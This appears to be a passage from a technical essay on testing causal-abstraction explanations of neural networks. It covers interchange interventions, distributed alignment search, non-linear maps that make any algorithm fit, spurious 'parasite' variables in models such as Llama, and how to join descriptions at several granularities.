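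The hypothesised algorithm has three steps. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two objects match, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two match, and the answer is "same relation" if $B_1 = B_2$. The network's first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. So $h_1 + h_2$ is the gap between the first two objects, and $h_3 + h_4$ is the gap between the last two. Call these gaps $a$ and $b$. The second layer computes

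$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \quad g_3 = a, \quad g_4 = b$$

and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$$

An output of 0 means "same relation", and anything above 0 means "different". To test the algorithm, we match $B_1$ to the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $B_2$ to $h_3$ and $h_4$. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

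| Run | $h_1$ to $h_4$ | $g_1$ to $g_4$ | Sum before the last ReLU | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | Same relation | $B_1=0$, $B_2=0$: same relation |
| (1,0,1,1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Different | $B_1=0$, $B_2=1$: different |
| (1,1,0,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Same relation | $B_1=1$, $B_2=1$: same relation |
| (1,1,0,0), with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Different | $B_1=0$, $B_2=1$: different |

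The last row shows the interchange intervention. The input is still (1,1,0,0), in which both pairs match, but the swapped neurons are set to the values they had on an input whose first pair did not match. The network's answer changes to "different", as the algorithm predicts.

The two 0.99s need minus signs because, with plus signs, the first run would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "different". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtract the same two terms in a larger version of the network, where a pair of arbitrary numbers represents each shape, so the gap between two mismatched objects can have any size. If the gaps are 0.5 and 0.8, $g_1 + g_2$ is 0.3, which would count as "different" although both pairs are mismatched. Subtracting 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.8) makes the sum negative, so the answer is correct.

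Some swaps should have no effect. On the input (1,0,0,1), $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 1 and 0. A source input that starts with (0,1) would replace them with 0 and 1, but both states count as $B_1 = 0$ (a small example of multiple realisation), and the output stays the same.

With 16 possible inputs, each variable has 256 combinations of base and source. The network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them because it depends only on the two gaps. The larger version has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations for each variable and 531,441 for swapping both variables at once. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked by computer that the outputs match on all of these too.

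A score of 50% here would be no evidence for the match, because matching $B_1$ to a neuron that affects nothing would give the same score. Swapping that neuron's value would never change the output, and the algorithm predicts no change for half of the combinations. Any reported accuracy should be compared with a baseline of this kind.

### Variables spread over several neurons

In the hand-built network, each comparison has two dedicated neurons. Trained networks seldom separate variables this cleanly, because training rewards only correct outputs, and a network can mix two variables across the same neurons in one layer and separate them in the next without making its outputs worse. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it helps represent several things at once.

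Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how such mixing can hide a correct account. Their example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1,1) and at most 1.28 for any other, so the network is correct on every input.

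The natural account has one variable that stores the first input and another that stores the second. Suppose we match the first variable to $h_1$ and, while the network processes (0,1), replace the value of $h_1$ with its value from (1,1). Both variables should now be 1, so the account predicts "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network answers "false", and the account appears to be wrong.

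But all the weights do is rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the neurons' values back, we get new coordinates that separate the inputs again:

$$z_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2 = x_2$$

Swapping $z_1$ instead of $h_1$ turns (0,1) into (1,1). Converting back to the original neurons gives values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the answer is "true". Every other swap in these coordinates also gives the predicted answer. Only the matching between the network and the account has changed.

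For a layer of $n$ neurons, let $Q$ be a rotation and $z = Qh$ the rotated state. If the first $k$ coordinates belong to the variable we want to swap, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big(z^{\text{source}}_1, \dots, z^{\text{source}}_k,\; z^{\text{base}}_{k+1}, \dots, z^{\text{base}}_n\big)$$

Researchers can't guess the right rotation for a layer with hundreds of neurons, so they learn it with distributed alignment search, a method introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues. The search starts with some rotation, makes swaps in the rotated coordinates and measures how far the network's outputs are from the causal model's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers can then score the learned rotation on swaps not used in the search, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables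 in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does.

The number of coordinates, $k$, must also be chosen. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables* tries several values and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, learns $k$ along with the rotation by giving each coordinate an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to use.

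A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the network's internal state in new coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the search in this more general form, with some coordinates set aside for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Each high-level variable has its own separate group of the new coordinates, so an account can be a constructive abstraction of the re-expressed network even if it isn't a constructive abstraction of the original neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that this is what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, though they recognise that a flexible enough map can make the claim trivial.

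### Results for the trained equality network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on hierarchical equality until it solved the task perfectly. They searched for the two comparisons and found a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, attempts to match the comparisons to groups of whole neurons had all failed. A researcher who tried only such groups would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't make the two comparisons.

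A second experiment shows that a perfect score does not establish what the matched coordinates contain. Geiger, Wu and colleagues further trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word, such as "dog" in the first and "mammal" in the second. They again found a perfect match, this time for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But they could split the matched coordinates into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping the coordinates therefore transferred both words and, with them, the relation between them, which the model may work out only later.

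The equality network's coordinates could not be split in this way. Those coordinates record whether two objects match but not which objects they are. This is much better evidence that the network has compared the objects by that point.

### Why correct outputs are not enough

Giving a network more test questions may not be enough to replace checking its internals. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an audit of 50 small networks. Each network receives three handwritten digits, each in red or green ink. Digits from 5 upwards count as large. If the first digit (the pointer) is small, it selects the left-hand digit of the other two, and if it is large, the right-hand one. The network must classify the selected digit as small or large.

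Each network has a separate part for each digit, which ends in a single unit that is either on or off. In 40 of the networks, the answer depends on these three units alone. The auditor therefore knows where to look, and only has to find out what turns each unit on. In the images available to the auditor, large digits are always red and small ones always green, which leaves four possibilities:

| What turns the unit on | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
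|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large size | Off | Off | On | On |
| Red ink | Off | On | Off | On |
| Both together | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Either one | Off | On | On | On |

Only the first and last columns occur in these images, and all four possibilities agree in those columns. With four possibilities for each of three digits, there are 4³ = 64 candidate accounts, and no number of such images can rule out any of them.

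Five of the networks trained only on images in which ink matched size, and they learned to respond to ink. They got 100% of new images of this kind right, slightly more than the networks that mostly learned to respond to size. But the intended account, in which the units respond to size, was wrong on 52% of tests that changed one or two features of an image. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that if an auditor uses only images in which ink matches size, however many, there is some network that fits the data for which the auditor's account will be wrong on at least 36% of these tests.

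Changing the images is a quick way to tell whether a unit responds to size or ink colour. Recolouring a large red digit green leaves a size unit on and turns a colour unit off. Replacing it with a small red digit does the opposite. There are two such facts to learn about each digit, or six in all.

The audit always chose the least demanding test on which the remaining candidates disagreed, then discarded the candidates that had predicted its result wrongly. It never needed more than six image tests to settle all predictions about changes to one or two features. No method can guarantee fewer, because there were 64 candidates and six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64. In all 53,496 runs where one of the candidates described the network, the surviving predictions were right on every permitted test.

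### Networks with a hidden bypass

In the other 10 networks, the pointer's unit responds to the pointer's size, but the network's answers don't depend on that unit. They depend on a second route for the pointer, which responds to ink. With image changes alone, the audit wrongly concluded that the pointer's unit responds to ink. All of its predictions about the networks' answers were still correct, because those answers depend on the second route. So even behaviour on deliberately altered images did not reveal how these networks work inside.

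Only reading the unit would mislead in a different way because the unit, like the barometer's needle, carries information without affecting what happens next. The pointer's size could be read correctly from the unit for 99% of digits in the "wrong" ink, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the network uses size to choose between the other two digits.

An interchange intervention can expose this, because changing the unit has no effect on the answer. But the automated audit missed it even when it could use such interventions. In every run that allowed up to two changes, the remaining candidates agreed with one another but were all wrong about the network. The audit ran only tests on which candidates disagreed, and in all 64 candidates the network uses the pointer's unit. When the audit did change that unit, to examine the left-hand digit, it treated the lack of any effect as evidence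 about that digit. Adding up to 20 randomly chosen tests exposed 93% of these false conclusions. Testers who compare rival accounts therefore also need some tests of what the accounts have in common.

These networks were unusually easy to audit because each variable had its own unit. Khanzadeh and colleagues note that an auditor would first have to learn an alignment between variables and neurons if a network spread each variable over many neurons.

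### Accounts that are right for some inputs

Most accounts of trained networks get intermediate scores. A score of, say, 70% is hard to interpret because the account might be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) try to identify which inputs an account fits.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tested several accounts of what each layer holds. In one account, the layer holds the sum of the first two numbers, and the network adds the third later. Suppose the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 5 + 1 + 6. If this account is right, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's should make the network output 6 + 4 = 10. In other accounts, the layer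 holds a single number, a different partial sum or the complete total.

The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, every account that included a separate number or a partial sum was only partly accurate. The account with the complete total scored 100% at every layer, because swapping enough of the network's state transfers the whole answer. But that account doesn't explain how the network computes the total.

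Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different accounts cover different inputs, and assigned the remaining inputs to the uninformative account. This creates a trade-off between coverage (the share of inputs with an informative account) and accuracy. Their second task was to evaluate short logical expressions, of which there are only 64. When they required 100% accuracy at layer 10, no single account covered more than about half of the inputs. One combination of two accounts covered 75%, and another covered 88%.

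When the required accuracy was only 80%, every account, alone or in combination, covered all 64 inputs. A score of 80% on this task is therefore very weak evidence for any particular account, because its rivals reach it too.

The coverage figures also need some caution, because the procedure assigns inputs to an account based on which swaps succeeded, then scores the account on swaps between those same inputs. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from the selection. The combined account would be more convincing with a rule that predicts which way the network will handle each new input. In one illustrative example, Pîslar and colleagues divide the inputs by the size of the first number, and others could test that kind of rule on new inputs.

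### How many swaps are enough?

Researchers usually estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a sample of swaps. They may watch the score as results come in and stop when it looks good, which tends to make the estimate too high. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods that stay valid under this kind of monitoring.

If testers fix the number of swaps $n$ in advance, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) says that with probability at least 95%, the true accuracy lies within

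$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 5,000 swaps the margin is 1.9 percentage points. If they want to be able to check after every swap and stop whenever they like, the simplest method gives a margin of 4.6 points for the same 5,000 swaps.

A more sophisticated method treats the test as a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets against the claim that the true accuracy is, say, 85%. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Testers can reject every accuracy against which a gambler reaches 20 dollars and keep the rest. This works well when results vary little, as when nearly all the swaps succeed.

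Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were smaller versions of the network that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. The best one kept 256 units. The betting method needed 64 swaps to establish that it was at least 90% accurate, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

That result held when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, which gave an estimated accuracy of 99%. With a 50% chance, the accuracy of the same explanation fell to 69%, and none of the smaller networks could be shown to reach 90%. So an accuracy figure means little unless the researchers also report how they chose the swaps.

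Testers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, but to keep the estimate fair, they then have to give less weight to the kinds of swap they over-sampled. If they try many explanations and report the best, they need a stricter standard for each one. Asiaee is clear that none of this shows whether the score measures the right thing.

### Learning the account instead of guessing it

All of these tests need someone to propose a high-level account first. This is feasible for a network that does addition, which people know how to do, but much harder for one that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements alone.

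Saulus and colleagues assume that the low-level variables influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. For example, if each of 100 neurons affects each of 100 others, there are 10,000 direct links. If all of this influence passes through one factor, 100 links into it and 100 links out are enough. They prove that when a system has this structure, the model made of these factors is a causal abstraction of it, in the sense of a uniform transformation. A neuron can contribute to several factors, which constructive abstraction allows only after a change of coordinates.

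Several sets of factors might fit the same links. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues add an "anchor" assumption, which is roughly that each factor has some low-level variables that influence only it, and some that are influenced only by it. The researchers don't need to know in advance which variables these are. Under this and some further conditions, the data determine the factors up to simple relabelling. The researchers tested the theory on simulated systems with known answers, and also examined what the method learned from a network that does arithmetic.

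The method's usefulness for neural networks depends on how well they fit its assumptions. If every neuron in one layer affects every neuron in the next, a single factor that carries the layer's entire state satisfies the definition but explains nothing. The method can find more informative factors only if many of the possible links are missing or weak enough to ignore. It also doesn't label the factors, so a researcher still has to work out what each one represents.

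## Does passing that check show that the network works as described?

Even if an account of a network passes every interchange intervention that researchers try, that result depends on the alignment map as well as on the network. Philosophers have known since the 1980s that almost anything can count as a computer if the map can be chosen freely.

### The rock that runs every program

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun also passes through slightly different states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we count $r_1$ and $r_3$ as A, and $r_2$ and $r_4$ as B, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. The same method works for any program and any object whose state keeps changing. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind against simple theories of what it takes to run a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention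 an even earlier version by Ian Hinckfuss.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a map ignores causal structure. On his theory, a system runs a program only if it divides into parts that match the parts of the program and affect one another as the program requires. In a cash register, for example, changing a stored carry from 0 to 1 has to raise the next digit by 1. Nothing in the rock plays that role. The labels fit the one series of states the rock went through, but they don't show what would have happened if one part had been different.

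Constructive abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement exact, because each high-level variable has its own group of parts and the two models must give matching results under interventions. But Putnam's argument still applies when researchers study neural networks, because they usually re-express the network's state with an alignment map before dividing it into parts.

### Any algorithm and any network

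Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that does the task. The match is perfect for all interchange interventions, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that they could go in a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
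- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never leave a layer in the same state.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every ordinary input.

A small example shows how the proof constructs the map. Suppose a network receives two bits and answers "true" only if both are 1. We number the four possible inputs, so that (0,0) is input 1, (0,1) is input 2, (1,0) is input 3 and (1,1) is input 4. Because the layer loses no information, its state identifies the input. We can then choose new coordinates in which the state for input 1 is (1, 1), the state for input 2 is (2, 2), and so on. We match the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable and leave the second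 unmatched.

If input 2 is the base and input 4 is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives the pair (4, 2). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can choose which state of the layer it stands for. If the account we are testing has a variable that stores the first input, then after the swap that variable is 1 and the second input is still 1, so the account predicts "true". We therefore let (4, 2) stand for a state that makes the network answer "true".

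A rival account has a variable for whether the two inputs are equal, and outputs "true" if they are equal and the first input is 1. After the same swap, this variable is set to "equal", but the base's first input is 0, so the account predicts "false". To make this account pass, we let (4, 2) stand for a state that makes the network output "false". We can treat the other 11 mixed pairs the same way. Both accounts then score 100% on the same network.

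The general proof does this layer by layer. There are more real numbers than inputs, so each coordinate can assign a different number to every input. If a state clearly leads to some output, all states close enough to it lead to the same output, so there is always an unused state for the next mixed pair. The network contributes only a record of which input it received and the ability to produce each possible answer, while the map contains a table of what the algorithm would output. Other scores that take the map as given, such as the causal abstraction error, have the same weakness.

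The condition about lost information excludes some networks. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, with each object coded as 0 or 1, a pair of circles puts the first layer's neurons in the same state as a pair of squares. No map could recover the first object's identity from that state, so an account that relies on it would fail. But many networks seem to lose no information. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certainly true of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, before training and if its numbers have unlimited precision.

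Real computers store numbers with limited precision. A number stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, so it cannot identify every possible text. The theorem therefore strictly applies only to idealised networks, and for real ones it matters more whether researchers can find such maps in practice.

### What researchers could find in practice

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compared rotations with more flexible maps, which were small invertible neural networks. Adding layers made these maps more flexible.

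The first task was hierarchical equality, and the trained network got more than 99% of ordinary inputs right. For the account with two separate comparisons, the best rotation was much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A flexible map was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed what might have been evidence that the network makes the comparisons early and has combined them by the third layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy.

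In the second task, a language model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango, then the unfinished sentence "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The account's one variable records whether the two names come in the same order both times. The researchers tested the account on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. Yet flexible maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. They could also match the account to the two small trained models that never learned the task, though less accurately.

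A model that can't do the task can still get a perfect score because a swap puts the layer into a state determined by the map, regardless of what the model would have answered by itself. Running the model without swaps would expose this particular mistake, but that doesn't help with a trained model that gets the ordinary answers right.

Geiger, Harding and Icard stress that such maps were hard to find, and write that even invertible networks with several layers could not learn them. That claim matches the results for only one account of hierarchical equality, in which the network copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. The score for this account stayed at about 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the layer did contain the first object's identity but that the map was too small to use it. For the other accounts, maps of this kind reached the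 high scores already described.

In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had learned something like the table in the proof.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers learn almost nothing from a perfect score if they allow any map, but if they allow only rotations, they may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. Róbert Csordás and others found an example in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a list of symbols. These networks read their input one item at a time. They stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the list as the size of the activation along that direction. The same symbol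 in two positions therefore lies along one line, so no rotation can give each position its own coordinates.

### Spurious variables under simple maps

Even when the map is restricted to rotations, or to something close to them, passing the check doesn't show that the network works as described. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activation space. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and moving the state along the other changes the answer. If the map combines them into one coordinate, swapping that coordinate makes it look as though the grouping controls the answer.

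Their thought experiment uses a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. With some invented numbers, suppose that the model writes "are" when its state along a "number" direction is above 0, and that both "the man" and "the woman" put it at −0.5. Now replace the two original coordinates with their sum and their difference, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees, and swap the sum:

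| State | Gender neuron | Number direction | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" (base) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" (source) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The swap changed the verb to "are", although both subjects are singular and the model does not use the gender neuron. The swap itself turned a difference in gender into a change in number.

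For any linear map, swapping one coordinate has the effect

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

The swap measures the difference between the two states along the direction $r$, then moves the base along the direction $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, so in the example a gender difference of 2 can shift the base along the number direction by at most 1. In a general linear map, $r$ and $w$ can differ, so a small difference in gender can produce a change in number of any size.

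Sutter and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the sorting direction, relative to the spread within each group. The same amount of stretching then moves a state across the boundary when the source is from the other group, and keeps it on its side when both are from the same group. They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

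### Gender, verbs and carried digits

The researchers then looked for such parasite features in real language models, without adding any neurons. They used maps that rotate the layer's state and then stretch or squeeze two of the new coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, they looked for a variable that makes verbs singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". They found one with strong effects in held-out sentences, though the model obviously doesn't follow this rule.

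Plain rotations had weaker effects in Pythia-1b. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best rotation typically multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 8, and the best of the more flexible maps by about 17. But in GPT2-medium, the best map of each kind multiplied the odds by about 12, so it would be risky to assume that rotations are safe.

Nobody would propose that gender controls the number of a verb, so a spurious match there does little harm. The second case is more worrying because it is plausible that a model that adds two-digit numbers has a variable for whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a model has a carry variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

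Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded at layer 20. If the model used these two coordinates to add, removing them should have damaged its addition. Its accuracy was 98.8% without them and 99.1% with them. Removing two random coordinates instead left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13. So the two coordinates may do a little, but the model can evidently add almost as well without them. (Language models can sometimes make up for a missing part, so this test isn't conclusive by itself.)

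A control experiment gives even better evidence that passing the check is not enough. The researchers trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. With 7, for example, a swap that removes the carry would lower 91 to 84. This worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. No sensible method of addition adds 7 for a carry, so success in changing the answer by 10 is poor evidence that the model carries a 1.

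### Telling a parasite from a genuine variable

The map stretches only two coordinates, so researchers can plot them on a plane. Sutter and colleagues moved the model's state to points across this plane, using randomly chosen sentences or sums, and recorded how the output changed at each point.

The example of a genuine variable was normal subject-verb agreement. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the part of the plane where the model predicts a singular verb, and those with plural subjects lay where it predicts a plural one. The same direction could therefore both separate the two groups of sentences and change the verb.

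For the parasite features, by contrast, all the ordinary inputs lay in a region where moving the state did not change the output. One diagonal of the plane separated the two groups of inputs, and the perpendicular diagonal separated the outputs. In the addition case, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but a state had to move along the other to change the answer by 10.

The diagnosis still involves some judgement, because *Parasite Features* defines a parasite as a combination of "causally independent" directions but doesn't define independence exactly for a neural network. One sign of independence is that the directions are at right angles, and another is knowing that gender is irrelevant to verb number. Carrying is relevant to addition, so the evidence there is the picture, the removal test and the control with other amounts. Together these are fairly convincing about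 the two coordinates, but they don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it could store one elsewhere or in a form that linear maps miss.

### The earlier dispute about illusions

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and others described a similar problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. As *Parasite Features* recounts the dispute, their illusions also combined two directions. The first separated the inputs but had no effect on the output. The second was dormant, meaning that it stayed the same across all ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated. Makelov and others considered the result unfaithful because it relied on the first direction, which the rest of the network doesn't use.

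Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a variable that the network really uses may also lie partly along such a direction. Suppose a network stores a variable by raising two neurons together, and later layers read only the first. The natural direction for the variable includes both neurons, so swapping it also changes the second neuron, which later layers ignore. This extra change is harmless, and the network still uses the variable.

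That seems right, and it means that researchers can't reject a match just because part of it has no effect. Parasite features are harder to excuse, because both of their directions can have their own functions. The model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". This also makes parasite features harder to detect. A dormant direction puts the network into a state that it never reaches normally, which a researcher might notice, whereas a swap that makes a singular subject look plural may leave the model in a state that it does reach normally.

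### Can several accounts pass?

Maxime Méloux and others showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the what-then-where strategy can give more than one result. Several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different parts of it. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when even unlimited evidence can't single out one answer. Even a unique result wouldn't show that the network works as described, because the only account that passes could still be a parasite.

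These accounts can make different predictions without contradicting one another. In the example with two inputs, one account predicts "true" after a swap and the other predicts "false". Each account has its own map, so the two swaps put the layer into different states, and both predictions are correct. The accounts conflict only if each is also taken to describe the steps by which the network reaches its ordinary answers. Interchange interventions test that claim indirectly at best.

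This helps explain why Geiger, Harding and Icard don't treat the theorem as a refutation. On the interventionist view, a causal explanation shows how to control a system and what would happen if something were different. Even a strange map does both if it passes every test. It even lets researchers change one variable without disturbing the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm we like, and they accept that a network with such a map implements the algorithm.

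They use another circuit for hierarchical equality to illustrate how little passing the check can show. One part of the circuit records whether the first two objects match. Another part computes the final answer from all four objects at once, and no part compares the last two objects separately. But we can work out whether the last two match from the other two results. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "same relation", the second pair must match too. A suitable map therefore turns this circuit into one that compares each pair separately.

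But it is now awkward to set the first comparison to "no match". We have to change the part that records it and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that uses only the last two objects and outputs "same relation" if they differ. Most people would say that the circuit doesn't solve the task by comparing two comparisons, even though this intervention gives the right result.

Geiger and colleagues agree that something is missing, but they think it is missing from the explanation, not from the claim that the network implements the algorithm. We usually want to know what a network will do with untested inputs or after further training. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing comparisons, we expect the child to solve it with up and down arrows too. A map that fits only the original cases gives us no reason to expect the network to generalize in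 this way.

Whether to use "implement" so broadly is partly a matter of terminology. Control may be all that matters to someone who wants to steer a model, but someone who wants to know whether the model will handle a new situation safely needs a faithful explanation, and a high score for control can't replace one.

### Do linearity, simplicity or generalisation help?

Requiring a linear map rules out the construction in the proof, because a rotation can't contain an arbitrary table of answers. It also gave more believable results in the task with two names. While the model with 410 million weights was learning the task, the best rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't formalize the intuition. The rotation also sometimes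 scored higher than the model itself. And requiring linearity excludes some genuine variables while still admitting spurious ones.

A less rigid approach is to ask how complicated the map has to be. Before the same model had learned the task, only a map with about eight layers was reliably near perfect. Later in training, maps with one or two layers were enough. This drop suggests that training had organised the relevant information, a change that can't be seen from the largest map's score alone. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful version of this comparison, because any success there can't come from learning.

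It is hard to decide how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's state. A complicated probe can learn the task itself instead of finding what the network represents. Researchers tried measuring how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels and how much information it takes to describe the probe, but they never agreed on a rule. Preferring simple maps would not rule out parasites anyway, since the maps used to find them were barely more complicated than rotations.

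Generalisation is the most promising of the three, but its usefulness depends on what has to generalise. Testing the map on new names exposed the failure in the task with two names, but the same kind of test did not expose a further parasite in Llama. The model had to classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the topic control the judgement, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. When they tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between topics still made the target judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. The sorting direction and the steering direction both worked for new words, so their combination did too.

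Geiger and colleagues set a more demanding test, that the account should predict the network's ordinary behaviour on new kinds of input. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others that used only linear maps. In one task, a model has to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the researchers can vary irrelevant details, such as the currency. Finding the relevant causal variables helped to predict the model's behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model got a new case right when it correctly matched the case to the procedure it already used.

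This is evidence that causal variables can be useful for prediction, although a parasite might have predicted equally well in the same cases. The disputed carry variable would be a good test case. Llama gets nearly 1 in 100 of these sums wrong. If it relies on the coordinates the map found, its mistakes should include sums where those coordinates hold the wrong carry and the answer is off by exactly 10. If the coordinates are a parasite, there is no reason to expect this pattern.

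## Can explanations of one AI model at several granularities be joined into one?

Researchers who look for a carry variable in Llama test one hypothesis at one layer. Others describe language models by their neurons, features, circuits or output text, often in separate studies. If all these descriptions are true of one model, it should be possible to join them into a single account of the model, from its weights to its behaviour.

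### One completion, five descriptions

A good language model continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification, and the sentences about Juana and Kristi were a version of it. Kevin Wang and others proposed the standard account of how GPT-2 small does it in 2022. Roughly, the model detects which name has occurred twice and outputs the other one. Attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones, carry out most of this computation.

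| Granularity | Kind of claim | What it predicts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model names the recipient | Answers to similar sentences | The effect of changing a part |
| Algorithm | Find the repeated name, output the other | The effect of swapping an intermediate result | Which parts carry out each step |
| Circuit | Some heads detect the repeat, others copy a name | Which parts the model needs for this task | Whether other models use the same parts |
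| Features | A direction stands for the repeated name | The effect of moving the state along it | How later layers combine it with other features |
| Neurons and weights | Every number in the network | Any output, by running the model | Which details matter |

Descriptions that agree on ordinary sentences can give different results on unusual ones. Given "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave the drink to", the behavioural description still predicts "Mary", but the algorithm gives no answer because both names occur twice.

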